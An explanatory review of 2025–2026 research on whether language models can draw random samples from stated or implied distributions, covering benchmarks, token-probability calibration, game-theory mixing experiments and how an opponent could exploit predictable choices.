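Coins and single digits are a narrow test of whether a model can match a distribution. *UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) contains 448 problems that cover 40 probability distributions. Some problems name the distribution and its parameters. Others describe a situation, such as an engineer inspecting six components with different failure rates, and the model has to give one possible outcome. The model also has to imitate the random output of short Python programs, shuffle lists, and respond to scenarios such as which of three servers responds first.

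The researchers asked each model every problem in 100 separate conversations, at a temperature of 1 and with reasoning switched off. They compared the answers with 10,000 draws from the correct distribution, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Its p-value is the probability that a correct source would produce a gap at least as large as the model's. The score for samples of size $N$ is the share of problems on which the p-value is not extremely small:

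$$\text{KS@}N=\frac{1}{448}\sum_{i=1}^{448}\mathbf 1\,[\,p_i\ge 0.0001\,].$$

Here $p_i$ is the p-value on problem $i$, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The threshold is lenient. With 100 answers, a model fails only if its cumulative shares are off by more than about 0.22 at some point. A model simulating a fair coin could answer "heads" 70 times in 100 and pass. If the prompt describes a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time, a model that always answers "heads" would also pass. This helps explain why problems with two outcomes were the easiest on average.

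Even so, no model passed more than a third of the problems with 100 answers:

| Source | KS@10 | KS@100 |
|---|---|---|
| Python random number generator | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 88.6% | 32.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.0% | 23.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 79.7% | 17.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.1% | 15.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 69.4% | 5.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.7% | 4.7% |
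| Qwen3.5 397B | 54.6% | 3.4% |

Newer and larger models didn't consistently do better. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored higher than GPT-5.4, and the smallest Qwen model in the table scored five times as high as the largest. Ten answers were rarely enough to show that a model was sampling from the wrong distribution, because a small sample can be consistent with many distributions. With a single answer, every model scores 100 percent, since even an impossible value gets a p-value of about 0.0002, which is high enough to pass.

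Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 9.6 percent of the problems with a narrow distribution but only 0.5 percent of those with a wide one. One would expect this from a model that keeps answering near the most typical value. GPT-4o did about equally well on both kinds, passing 27 and 25 percent.

The newest models in these results are GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from early 2026, and their developers have both released stronger models since. Reasoning was also switched off, which makes the results less informative about models that normally reason. In a separate experiment with four open-weight models, reasoning raised the score by between 0 and 3.5 percentage points, but Abaskohi and colleagues limited replies to 4,096 tokens.

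In the benchmark, as in West and Potts's comparison, base models scored higher than tuned ones. On the text and code problems, the base version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 11.3 percent and the tuned version 2.8 percent. The base versions of Qwen3.5 2B and Ministral 3 3B also did better, by 3.3 and 1.3 points. These detailed results contradict the paper's discussion, which describes tuning as a modest improvement on this score.

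A high score wouldn't show that a model's answers are independent within a conversation, because each answer comes from a new conversation. In the shuffling task, the score uses only the rank of each shuffled list's first item, so a model could pass by choosing that item at random and always leaving the others in the same order. Even by this standard, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed none of the shuffling problems.

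Asking for ten values in each reply instead of one produced the largest improvement. Nemotron's score on the text and code problems rose by 17 points to 52 percent, and two of the three smaller models in the experiment gained 14 and 18 points. The models may have used the earlier values in each reply to spread out the later ones, as the tuned Llama models did when they avoided repeats. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test can't distinguish such spreading from better random sampling, so a tester would also have to count repeats or runs within each list.

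## From outputs back to probabilities

Measures of a model's choices, including the win rate, give only indirect evidence about the probabilities behind those choices, because a model can produce random-looking output in more than one way.

### Three routes to random-looking output

Lovering and colleagues list three ways to do well in the prediction game. The simplest is to have calibrated probabilities and sample from them. For example, a model can give "heads" and "tails" a probability of one half each and answer with a single token sampled at a temperature of 1.

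A player's probabilities could also be uncalibrated at the moment of answering because an internal random process has already settled the answer. In a language model, such a process has to work through the text. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) points out that the network computes the same probabilities whenever it receives the same text, and that the randomness comes from the software that draws the tokens. A model that answers with one token therefore can't use such a process. If a model writes something first, such as an arbitrary string, those earlier tokens may determine an answer that it then gives with near certainty.

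This only works if the earlier tokens vary enough. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100, it returned 42 in 78 percent of 200 calls. Suppose the model used that number to simulate a 70/30 choice between A and B, choosing A for any number up to 70. Every 42 would lead to A, so A would come up at least 78 percent of the time. Prompts that guided GPT-4o through a sampling algorithm hardly helped. Across five tasks, the average total variation distance from the target was 0.48 with the algorithm and 0.52 without it.

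The remaining possibility is a systematic procedure that only looks random, such as going through the digits of pi and choosing heads for every even digit. A tester can catch the simplest version by starting many new games, because it produces the same sequence each time. This check fails if the player starts from a random place in pi, but picking that place requires a source of randomness.

For someone who only needs fair draws, it doesn't matter whether they come from calibrated token probabilities or from random choices made earlier in the text. But Lovering's team started with a definition of calibration based on next-token probabilities, and only the first method satisfies it.

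### What a failure rules out

Let $C$ mean that a model's probabilities match the context, $S$ that the software draws from them unchanged, and $R$ that the outputs are random. Then

$$C \text{ and } S \;\Rightarrow\; R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{not } R \;\Rightarrow\; \text{not } C \text{ or not } S.$$

The argument doesn't work in reverse, because the other two routes also produce random-looking outputs. This is why Lovering and colleagues describe their problem as one-sided. Since the models played badly, the team could at least conclude that the models weren't drawing faithfully from calibrated probabilities.

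One remaining explanation is that the software changed the probabilities. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) ran Alibaba's Qwen3 models at the recommended settings, which include a temperature of 0.6 and a "top-p" of 0.95. With this top-p, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 95 percent and discards the rest. If a model gives two options exactly the 90 and 10 percent that a prompt asks for, the temperature changes these to 97.5 and 2.5 percent. The first option then passes 95 percent by itself, so the software discards the second, and even a perfectly calibrated model would choose the first every time.

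But the settings don't explain the failures Gu's team found. The team varied three settings, including temperature and top-p, one at a time, and Qwen3's samples still clearly failed the tests for uniform and normal distributions. Testers of closed models can't always run this check, since providers hide some settings and are withdrawing others.

A model may also have misread the instruction. Jang and colleagues had good evidence against this for GPT-4o. When they asked for A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, it chose A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the probabilities, it switched to B. In another task, options 1 and 5 each had probability one half, and the three options between them had probability zero. GPT-4o avoided the middle options as instructed, but it always chose 1. It could also describe the target distributions almost perfectly when asked. It had evidently read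 the numbers, so the most likely explanation is that its output probabilities were wrong.

A failure over a long game is harder to interpret than a failure across separate calls. GPT-4o's win rate of 0.36 shows that its choices were predictable from its earlier ones, but its first flip could still have been fair.

### What the token probabilities showed

Lovering's team could check the probabilities directly, because every model they tested returned them at the time. They wrote three sets of unfinished sentences:

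| Dataset | Example | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Marbles | a bag holds 17 red and 99 blue marbles, and Billy draws one | 165,000 |
| Word problems | lightning strikes one tree in a grove of 17 spruces and 99 cedars | 33,600 |
| Intervals | a uniform draw from 2 up to, but not including, 5 | 4,500 |

The marble set also included shirts, paint and other colored objects. For each option, the team added up the probabilities of its common spellings, such as "red" and "Red", with and without a space in front.

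Take a bag with 51 purple and 98 white marbles. The right probabilities are 34.2 percent for purple and 65.8 percent for white. GPT-4o gave 24.5 and 75.5 percent. The team measured the error with the Wasserstein distance, which in general measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another. Here its values equal the straight-line distance between the two pairs of probabilities:

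$$\sqrt{(0.245-0.342)^2+(0.755-0.658)^2}\approx 0.137.$$

The second measure, which the team calls relative entropy, is the Shannon entropy of the model's probabilities minus that of the correct ones. (The term usually means the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is a different quantity.) In this example it is $0.803-0.927=-0.124$ bits, and the negative value means that GPT-4o's probabilities were too concentrated. A value of zero wouldn't prove calibration, because a model that gave purple 65.8 percent and white 34.2 percent would have the right entropy but a distance of 0.446.

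Swapping the two colors changed the result. With 51 white and 98 purple marbles, GPT-4o gave white only 9.5 percent, and the distance rose to 0.349.

The average distances, where lower is better, include several simple rules for comparison:

| Source of the probabilities | Marbles | Word problems | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on the larger number | 0.15 | 0.17 | – |
| Random probabilities | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
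| 100% on the larger number | 0.47 | 0.44 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.22 |

On the first two datasets, all 12 models did worse than a rule that always puts 70 percent on the larger number, and even worse than probabilities made from random numbers. The 70 percent rule does well partly because of how the team chose the numbers. The average problem had an entropy of 0.81 bits, the same as a 75/25 split, so a guess of 70/30 is often close. But for Tommy's 98 blue and 99 red marbles, where the correct probability of red is 50.3 percent, the rule is off by about 20 percentage points. GPT-4o gave red 99.7 percent, which is off by 49 points.

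When two options share all the probability, dividing the distance by $\sqrt2$ gives the error in either one. GPT-4o's distance of 0.40 on the marbles therefore corresponds to an average error of about 28 percentage points. The distance is harder to interpret for the word problems because the GPT models put much of their probability on words that weren't among the options, which also increases the distance.

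The team also compared eight open-weight base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The tuned versions had lower entropy on all three datasets, by an average of 0.50 bits on the marbles, 0.36 on the word problems and 1.19 on the intervals. On the intervals, the base models gave the most likely number an average probability of 28 percent, close to the correct 23 percent, while the tuned models gave it 66 percent. But the base models weren't well calibrated on the marbles, where they put only 30 to 54 percent of their probability on the two colors. Because only the tuned models received an instruction to match the numbers, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tuning.

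### Later measurements

These 12 models date from 2023 and 2024. Kensho's follow-up found that GPT-5.2, with reasoning off, still favored whichever color had more marbles. Other research from 2026 separates the causes better.

Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and changed only the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They took the difference between a base model's weights and its tuned version's, then added a fraction $\alpha$ of it to the base model:

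$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}}).$$

For Qwen2.5, the average total variation distance from the target rose from 0.20 at $\alpha=0$ to 0.46 at $\alpha=1$, and to 0.52 when the team overshot to $\alpha=1.25$. The probability of the most likely answer rose from 0.59 to 0.95. Further training doesn't always have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the same base model trained further on a huge amount of text without instructions, had a distance of 0.17, slightly better than the base model's 0.20 in that comparison. The evidence that tuning makes calibration worse is therefore strong for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, but the team had no matched pairs of larger models.

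They also read GPT-4o's log-probabilities, which shows how much outputs can leave unknown. If a model gives the same answer in 200 out of 200 calls, a tester can be 95 percent confident that all other answers together have a probability below 1.5 percent. With two options, this means that their scores differ by at least about 4.2. For some targets, the actual gap was more than 14, so the second option would come up less than once in a million draws at a temperature of 1. Turning a gap of 14 into a 70/30 split would take a temperature of

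$$T=\frac{14}{\ln(7/3)}\approx 17,$$

and OpenAI's API allowed at most 2.

For answers that take several tokens, calibration requires the right probabilities at every step. Suppose a model writes a uniform random number from 1 to 12 one digit at a time. The first digit should be 1 with probability 4/12, because 1, 10, 11 and 12 all start with it, and each digit from 2 to 9 should have probability 1/12. After a first digit of 1, the model should stop with probability 1/4.

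In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) tested 12 open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters against this step-by-step standard, and also drew 1,000 separate answers per prompt. With reasoning off, the typical error in the answers fell by a factor of two to four after extra training on random draws, and the error in the token probabilities fell by roughly a factor of ten.

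### Fresh conversations and running sequences

When a tester opens a new conversation for each flip, the share of heads estimates the probability of heads for that prompt, and the usual margins of error apply. If the true probability is one half, the 95 percent margin is about 9 percentage points for 120 replies and 4.5 for 480, the sample sizes that Foster used for each problem.

A running sequence doesn't provide such an estimate, because the probabilities can change with every choice. For example, a model might pick heads with probability 0.9 when heads are level with or behind tails, and 0.1 when they are ahead. Over a long sequence, almost exactly half of its choices would be heads, but a tester who opened a new conversation for each flip would get heads 90 percent of the time. In either set-up, an opponent who kept count could guess 90 percent of the choices correctly.

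Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, tested 11 models on 15 distributions, asking for 1,000 values both in a single reply and in 1,000 separate calls. In single replies, the median model passed one of the 15 tests, and GPT-4o did best with six. In separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed none. One test was a coin that lands heads 70 percent of the time. GPT-4o passed it in a single reply, but in separate calls its share of heads was off by about 0.3, the error a model would make by always answering heads.

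Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to self-correction within the list. This is plausible, since several of Foster's models also reached an even split only when they could see their past choices. But the tests in both set-ups ignored the order of the values, so passing them doesn't show that a model drew the values independently.

Gu's team looked at the order of the values and found that when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a long list of digits, the pattern sometimes repeated every ten values. They also collected the first value from many lists, which is a useful check because the model has no earlier values to compensate for. These first values didn't follow the target distribution, and for normal distributions they always fell within a very narrow range.

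### Pooling over prompt versions

When a tester counterbalances a prompt, as Foster did, the average can hide whether the model's choices vary at all for any single version. If the model picks heads with probability $p_v$ on version $v$ of $V$ versions, and $\bar p$ is the average, the variance of a choice splits into two parts:

$$\bar p(1-\bar p)=\frac1V\sum_v p_v(1-p_v)+\frac1V\sum_v(p_v-\bar p)^2.$$

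The first part of the variance comes from randomness in the model's answers to a fixed prompt, and the second comes from differences between prompts, which the tester introduced. A fair coin has $\bar p=1/2$ and all of its variance in the first part. A model that always picks the first option can have the same average if half the prompts swap the order of the options, but all of its variance is in the second part.

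Comparing pairs of replies to the same version is a simple way to separate these cases. Two replies agree with probability $p_v^2+(1-p_v)^2$, which is one half for a fair coin and 1 for a fixed choice. For example, Gemma 4 split evenly as Row at $k=2$, but its replies to the same prompt agreed 100 percent of the time. A chi-square test can also check whether all versions share one probability. This test rejected a common probability in 35 of 36 cases when the three open-weight models answered without reasoning at $k=4$ and $k=8$.

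The same problem affects researchers who use models in place of survey respondents. They describe a different person in each prompt, then pool the answers. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o each pair of person description and question 50 times, and for 57 percent of the pairs it gave the same answer every time. When they shuffled the order of the options and varied the phrasing, the pooled answers came closer to those of real respondents, and the average total variation distance between the two fell from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and opening words had almost no effect.

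The added variation also brought the differences between Democratic and Republican respondents closer to the real ones, so it was more than noise and can be useful for a survey. But much of the randomness came from the program that picked the prompt version, so the better average doesn't show that the model can draw from the right distribution when the prompt stays the same.

### Models that reason first

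When a model reasons before it answers, each reasoning path acts like a different prompt for the final token. The variance splits in the same way, with reasoning paths in place of prompt versions. But the model itself produces the variation between paths, so that variation counts as part of the model's randomness.

A tester has to rerun the whole reply, including the reasoning, to estimate the overall probability of heads. Keeping one piece of reasoning and redrawing only the last token estimates the probability for that reasoning alone. A tester with access to log-probabilities could average the probability of heads at the final token over many pieces of reasoning instead of counting answers. This is never less precise than counting, but it helps very little if nearly all the final probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In that case, testers who see only the answers lose little precision, and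 their main difficulty is that each draw requires a full stretch of reasoning.

Gu and colleagues avoided the problem by turning reasoning off when they examined token probabilities. When asked for a uniform random digit, OLMo 3 7B Think, an open reasoning model, gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 percent, while its base model gave every digit between 6 and 14 percent. These figures describe the model's answers without reasoning, which may be quite different from its normal behavior, and the direction of the difference isn't predictable. Turning reasoning off made Qwen3 more biased in Gu's tests, and it answered only 42 when asked for a number from 1 to 100. In Foster's tests with stated odds, the newer Qwen3.8 was further from the target with reasoning on.

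Sampling settings also matter more for these models, because the temperature can change even an exact 50/50 split. Suppose a model reasons in one of four ways. Three of them lead to heads and have a probability of 1/6 each, while the fourth leads to tails and has a probability of 1/2. At a temperature of 1, heads and tails are equally likely. If the first token of the reasoning determines which path the model takes, a temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities before rescaling them, and heads comes up with probability

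$$\frac{3\times(1/6)^2}{3\times(1/6)^2+(1/2)^2}=\frac14.$$

An estimate from repeated replies therefore applies to one prompt and one group of settings, but that may be enough for an opponent. Gu's team told three Gemini models to choose one of four servers to inspect, with equal probability, so that an attacker couldn't exploit the pattern. In 1,024 separate calls per model, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each inspected the server they chose least often only about once per thousand. An attacker who targeted that server would succeed 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if the choice were uniform. The attacker wouldn't need to know whether the bias arose in the reasoning or in the final token.

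## Choosing the right mix and carrying it out

Anyone who wants to fix a model's exploitable habits needs to know where they come from, although an attacker can exploit them without knowing. A player who should randomize has to work out the right mix, decide to use it, and then produce choices that follow it. A failure at any of these steps can lead to the same exploitable habit.

Suppose a model playing Row in the asymmetric matching pennies game chooses Top in 100 conversations out of 100, although equilibrium play is Top half the time. It may have concluded that Top is simply the better move. It may have found the 50/50 mix, noticed that both moves earn the same at equilibrium, and settled for Top. Or it may have tossed an imaginary coin that always came up Top. The tester sees 100 Tops in each case, and more replies to the same prompt wouldn't settle the matter. A different task can,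 because the tester can take some of the steps out of the model's hands:

| Task | Who finds the mix | Who decides to use it | Who supplies the randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game with payoffs only | model | model | model |
| Game with an instruction to be random | model | tester | model |
| Stated-odds task | tester | tester | model |
| Game with random numbers on offer | model | model | tester |

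In a stated-odds task, the prompt gives the probabilities and asks only for a choice. A model that fails this task can't choose each option with the right frequency, however well it understands game theory.

### Twenty models that knew the equilibrium

Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, had each of 20 models play 100 separate games of rock-paper-scissors. The prompt instructed the model to reason about the Nash equilibrium and then choose a move on that basis. All 20 models correctly stated that each move should have probability one third, but their choices didn't match those probabilities. The total variation distance from equal shares ranged from 0.107 for GPT-4-turbo to 0.667 for Qwen-2.5-Max.

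Qwen-2.5-Max's distance was two thirds, the maximum, so it made the same move every time. GPT-4-turbo's distance corresponds to one move coming up 44 times in 100, which is near the limit of what chance would plausibly produce. o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro also scored above 0.6. The paper's text includes Grok-3 in this group, but its table gives Grok-3 a distance of 0.213. At that distance, no move can have come up more than about 55 times in 100.

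Larger models weren't better. Averaged over six orderings of the three moves, the distance was 0.167 for the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and 0.472 for the one with 405 billion.

The experiment shows that the models could find the mix, at least in a game this famous. It can't fully separate the other two steps, because the prompt asked for "an exact action", not a random one. Guo and colleagues print a GPT-4o reply in which the model says it will choose at random and then names a move, so it had decided to mix in that reply, but they don't report how many replies did the same. In a follow-up, they told the models to pick one of six meaningless strings with probability 1/6 each, and the choices clustered around the middle of the list, so at least part of the failure comes from producing the choices.

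### Always the likelier option

*Failure to Mix* isolates this step with a simple prompt that asks for "1" with a given probability and "0" otherwise. The researchers made 100 separate calls at each probability. All eight models nearly always answered "0" when the prompt called for "1" 49 percent of the time, then switched to "1" just above 50 percent.

The same thing happened when the models had to work out the odds themselves. In one problem, a fragment of genetic material matches two genes equally well, and 1,000 earlier fragments were assigned to gene A and 1,500 to gene B. To keep the totals representative, the model should choose A 40 percent of the time. Five models calculated this figure but then chose B in nearly every reply.

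Foster found the same behavior in models from 2026, using nine probabilities from 1 to 99 percent and 12 versions of each prompt. With reasoning on and unequal odds, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 chose the more likely letter in every reply. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, compared with about 166 expected from draws at the stated probabilities. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning chose it in 46 of 3,840, compared with about 666 expected.

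This habit accounts for most of the error in the task. If a model always picks the likelier letter, and its share is off by $e$ percentage points when the odds are even, its average error over the nine probabilities is

$$\frac{2\,(1+10+25+33.3)+e}{9}\approx 15.4+\frac{e}{9}.$$

The six models' errors ranged from 15.5 to 18.7 points. At even odds, Gemini picked the letter named in the instruction 51 percent of the time and Nemotron picked it 90 percent of the time, with the other four in between. Gemini's 51 percent is the average of 35 percent when that letter came first in the prompt and 67 percent when it came second.

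Some models tried to draw at random. In a keyword search of the reasoning, Foster found that about 65 percent of Gemma 4's replies included the result of an imagined draw. At least 2,300 of those replies must have involved unequal odds. Fair draws would have favored the less likely letter in roughly 400 of them, but Gemma 4 never chose it. The search is crude because it only finds phrases, but it suggests that the model picked its "random" numbers to fit the more likely answer. 88 percent of Nemotron's replies included a remark that it couldn't generate a random outcome.

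### Describing the odds and drawing from them

A model that can't draw from a distribution can often still describe it, as GPT-4o did in experiments by Jang and colleagues. Besides the sampling algorithm, they tried six other ways to improve its single draws, such as pointing out its bias, giving examples or asking for step-by-step reasoning. None brought the average distance from the target below 0.43. When the prompt asked for the whole distribution, either as probabilities or as a list of typical outcomes, the distance fell to 0.03.

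This is weak evidence of understanding, because the prompt already contained the target and the model could more or less copy it. Jang and colleagues' survey questions are a better test, because the prompt didn't contain the answer. When they asked GPT-4o how the public had answered, its estimates differed from the real results by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.46 when it answered as one simulated respondent at a time. The two kinds of error were essentially uncorrelated across questions, so estimating a distribution well didn't help the model draw from it.

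### Quotas in place of draws

Showing a model its earlier choices changes its behavior without making it random. In *Failure to Mix*, models that gave two answers in one reply still gave the more probable answer first, then used the second to compensate. If the prompt called for "1" 49 percent of the time, the usual pair was "0" followed by "1". When the models gave ten answers and the prompt called for "1" 15 percent of the time, most clustered around exactly one "1" per reply, which independent draws would produce only 35 percent of the time. Qwen 3 instead gave no "1" in 98.8 percent of its replies.

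The alternation in Foster's ten-choice sequences was just as regular. At even odds, all 48 of Gemma 4's sequences contained five of each letter, as did 46 of Qwen3.8's, while a fair coin would do this in about 12 of 48. Alternation can't produce odds of one in three, so at those odds the two models kept to a nearly fixed count instead. Gemma 4 chose the less likely letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 41, compared with about 12 for independent draws. The three commercial models almost always chose the more likely letter at unequal odds. Out of 960 choices each, Haiku picked the less likely letter 5 times, Gemini 17 and Luna 25, against an expected 166.

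Quota filling can make a model look better than a random source. *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that samples from language models sometimes matched a target distribution more closely than samples from a true random sampler. But if a player limits itself to three uses of one letter in every ten choices, an opponent who knows this can predict the remaining choices once that letter has appeared three times.

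### How the models played the asymmetric game

In the game, the models also had to work out the mix. At $k=8$, Row's prize for Top and Left is eight times the base prize, and in equilibrium Row chooses Top 50 percent of the time. With reasoning on, each of the six models in Foster's experiment chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of its replies as Row. In Goeree and Holt's experiment, 96 percent of people chose Top.

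Column should choose Left 25 percent of the time at $k=4$ and 12.5 percent at $k=8$. Gemini never chose Left at either value. Nemotron chose it 47 percent of the time at both values, because it nearly always picked the first option listed. Luna's share fell from 34 to 23 percent, which is the right direction, but it was too high at both values.

To see how the models chose, Foster read a random sample of 68 replies from four of them. All 12 of Qwen3.8's replies and all 16 of Gemma 4's contained the correct equilibrium mix, as did 17 of Haiku's 20. The replies then argued for a single move instead of using the mix. As Column, the models often chose Right because it had the larger share in the equilibrium mix, 7/8. Other replies noted that both moves would earn the same and chose Left because it raised the players' joint earnings.

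Gemini's reasoning was different. As Row, it usually predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top the better choice. As Column, it predicted that Row would try for the large prize, so it chose Right. Each argument makes sense by itself, but Row would do better with Bottom against a Column who reasons this way. Gemini also recognized the experiment fairly often, naming Goeree or Holt in 42 percent of its Row replies at $k=4$ and a base prize of \$100. Some of its resemblance to people could therefore come from descriptions of the experiment in its training data.

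A nearly correct mix can also be misleading, because the model may not have decided to randomize. As Column at $k=8$, Haiku chose Left in 16.7 percent of replies, close to the equilibrium rate of 12.5 percent. Two of its replies to the same prompt agreed 73 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for the equilibrium mix, so an opponent would have seen something close to proper mixing. But the replies that Foster read contained no decision to randomize. Each gave reasons for a single move, and that move varied between replies.

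### Offering a randomizer tool

Foster then repeated both tasks with a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. The model could request up to four numbers and decided whether and how to use them. The tool's output included no advice about odds or moves.

In the stated-odds task, this almost eliminated the error. The models requested a number for nearly every decision and applied a correct rule, such as choosing the named letter if the number was below its stated probability. Their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points. Exact draws would still show an error by chance, of about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the open-weight ones, which is lower because they gave more replies.

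In the game, the tool helped some models much more than others:

| Model | Row decisions with a draw, $k=8$ | Top as Row, $k=8$: no tool → tool | Left as Column, $k=8$: no tool → tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 95% → 55% | 17% → 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 98% → 58% | 23% → 16% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 97% → 53% | 47% → 31% |
| Qwen3.8 | 55% | 99% → 74% | 2% → 9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 99% → 78% | 0% → 0% |
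| Gemma 4 | 1% | 100% → 99% | 15% → 9% |
| Equilibrium mix | – | 50% | 12.5% |

Gemma 4 drew a number in 98 percent of its decisions at $k=2$, where the two moves are equally attractive, but in only 7 percent at the higher prizes. It could carry out a mix and usually identified the right one, so it failed because it seldom randomized at those prizes. Nemotron did randomize, and its play as Row was close to correct, but as Column it still chose Left far too often, which suggests that it was using the wrong odds. Haiku came close to equilibrium in both roles once it had random numbers.

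The prompt that offered Haiku the tool also mentioned random numbers, which may have suggested mixing to the model. As Foster acknowledges, the comparison can't separate the effect of the numbers from the effect of the paragraph that described them. It therefore doesn't show that Haiku had lacked only a source of randomness. A prompt that mentioned randomizing but offered no tool would help to separate the two effects.

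### What an opponent could gain

An opponent can't always gain much from a player's wrong mix. If Row always plays Top, Column can play Right and earn $2u$ instead of the equilibrium payoff of $1.5u$, where $u$ is the base prize, a gain of one third. If Column always plays Right at $k=8$, as Gemini did, Row can switch to Bottom and earn $2u$ instead of $1.875u$, a gain of about 7 percent. Nemotron's play as Column looked more random, with 47 percent Left, but Row could earn about $4.3u$ against it by always playing Top, more than twice the equilibrium payoff.

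To measure exploitability from a limited number of replies, Foster split the replies to each prompt version at random into two halves. The first half served to choose the opponent's best move, $a^*$, and the second to calculate what that move would earn. If $\bar u_2(a^*)$ is the opponent's average payoff against the second half and $v$ is the equilibrium payoff, then

$$\text{gain}=\frac{\bar u_2(a^*)-v}{v}.$$

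The split prevents a perfect randomizer from looking exploitable. Suppose a player flips a fair coin ten times and an opponent then picks whichever side came up more often. Because the opponent picks after seeing the flips, that side would match 62 percent of them on average, compared with 50 percent of ten new flips.

Averaged over both roles and all prizes, the opponent's gains as a percentage of the equilibrium payoff were as follows, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets:

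| Model | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8 | −1.5 (−7.3 to 4.3) |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6 | 3.7 (−1.9 to 9.3) |
| Qwen3.8 | 21.5 | 3.9 (2.1 to 5.8) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9 | 6.6 (4.0 to 9.2) |
| Gemma 4 | 24.1 | 11.1 (8.9 to 13.3) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2 | 13.7 (10.1 to 17.3) |

The bottom four models were clearly still exploitable with the tool. For Haiku and Luna, the opponent's gain could be zero, but that doesn't prove they were safe. Luna's estimate is almost the same as Qwen3.8's, and the main difference is that Luna gave a quarter as many replies. The method can also underestimate the possible gain, because an opponent who has seen only five replies to a prompt will sometimes pick the wrong move. Foster calculated that an opponent who knew Luna's exact probabilities might gain as much as 18.5 percent.

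### A race that supplies the random choice

*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) tests the decision to randomize more directly. It introduces a game based on the Chinese story of Tian Ji, who won a series of horse races by choosing cleverly which horse to enter in each. Each player has seven horses with speeds from 1 to 7. In each of seven rounds, both players enter an unused horse at the same time. The player with the faster horse earns a point, and each player earns half a point for a tie. The player with more points at the end wins.

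The game is in equilibrium when both players pick at random from their remaining horses. Yang checked this numerically, but it can also be shown with a simple argument. If the opponent picks at random, each of the player's horses is equally likely to meet any of the opponent's, whatever order the player chooses, so no plan does better than any other. The game's structure is less familiar than that of rock-paper-scissors, so a model is less likely to have memorized the answer.

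Before each move, the system suggested a randomly selected horse, which the model could enter or ignore. Yang scored the moves by comparing two explanations: that the model was randomizing and tended to accept the suggestion, or that it was following its own plan. With $L$ horses left, accepting the suggestion multiplies the odds in favor of randomizing by $0.6L+0.4$, and rejecting it multiplies them by 0.4. In the first round, where $L=7$, accepting multiplies the odds by 4.6.

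Five models played ten tournaments for each pairing. Doubao 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini mostly ignored the suggestions, even when the prompt stated that random selection was the equilibrium. With that hint, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the suggestions much more often, especially against each other. They did so less against the weaker models, whose predictable play they could exploit. A prompt that told the Tian Ji story and encouraged clever strategies sometimes led even the stronger models to use fixed plans. In one such game, o4-mini first guessed that random play was the equilibrium but later rejected that idea.

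The score measures whether a model accepts suggestions, which isn't quite the same as deciding to randomize. A model could score highly by accepting whatever the system offers without understanding the game, while one that invented a good random method of its own would score poorly. The difference between prompts is more informative, since the suggestions were available under all of them. It indicates that the stronger models were able and willing to use outside randomness but often needed to be told that it was the right strategy.

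### Words and positions

One proposed cause of these failures is that models favor words that appeared often in their training data. Guo and colleagues counted "rock", "paper" and "scissors" in large text collections and found "paper" the most common in all of them. In one collection of web pages, "paper" appeared 23.7 million times and "rock" 10.7 million. Most of the models still favored rock. This rules out raw word counts as the main cause, but training text could still have an influence. Most uses of "paper" have nothing to do with the game, and the counts don't measure how often people write each word as a move, which could matter more.

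The researchers then replaced the three moves with meaningless ten-letter strings. The choices were still far from equal, so the familiar words can't be the whole cause. Blocking a favorite answer doesn't help much either. When Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o not to pick 42 as its random number, it picked 37 in 52 percent of calls.

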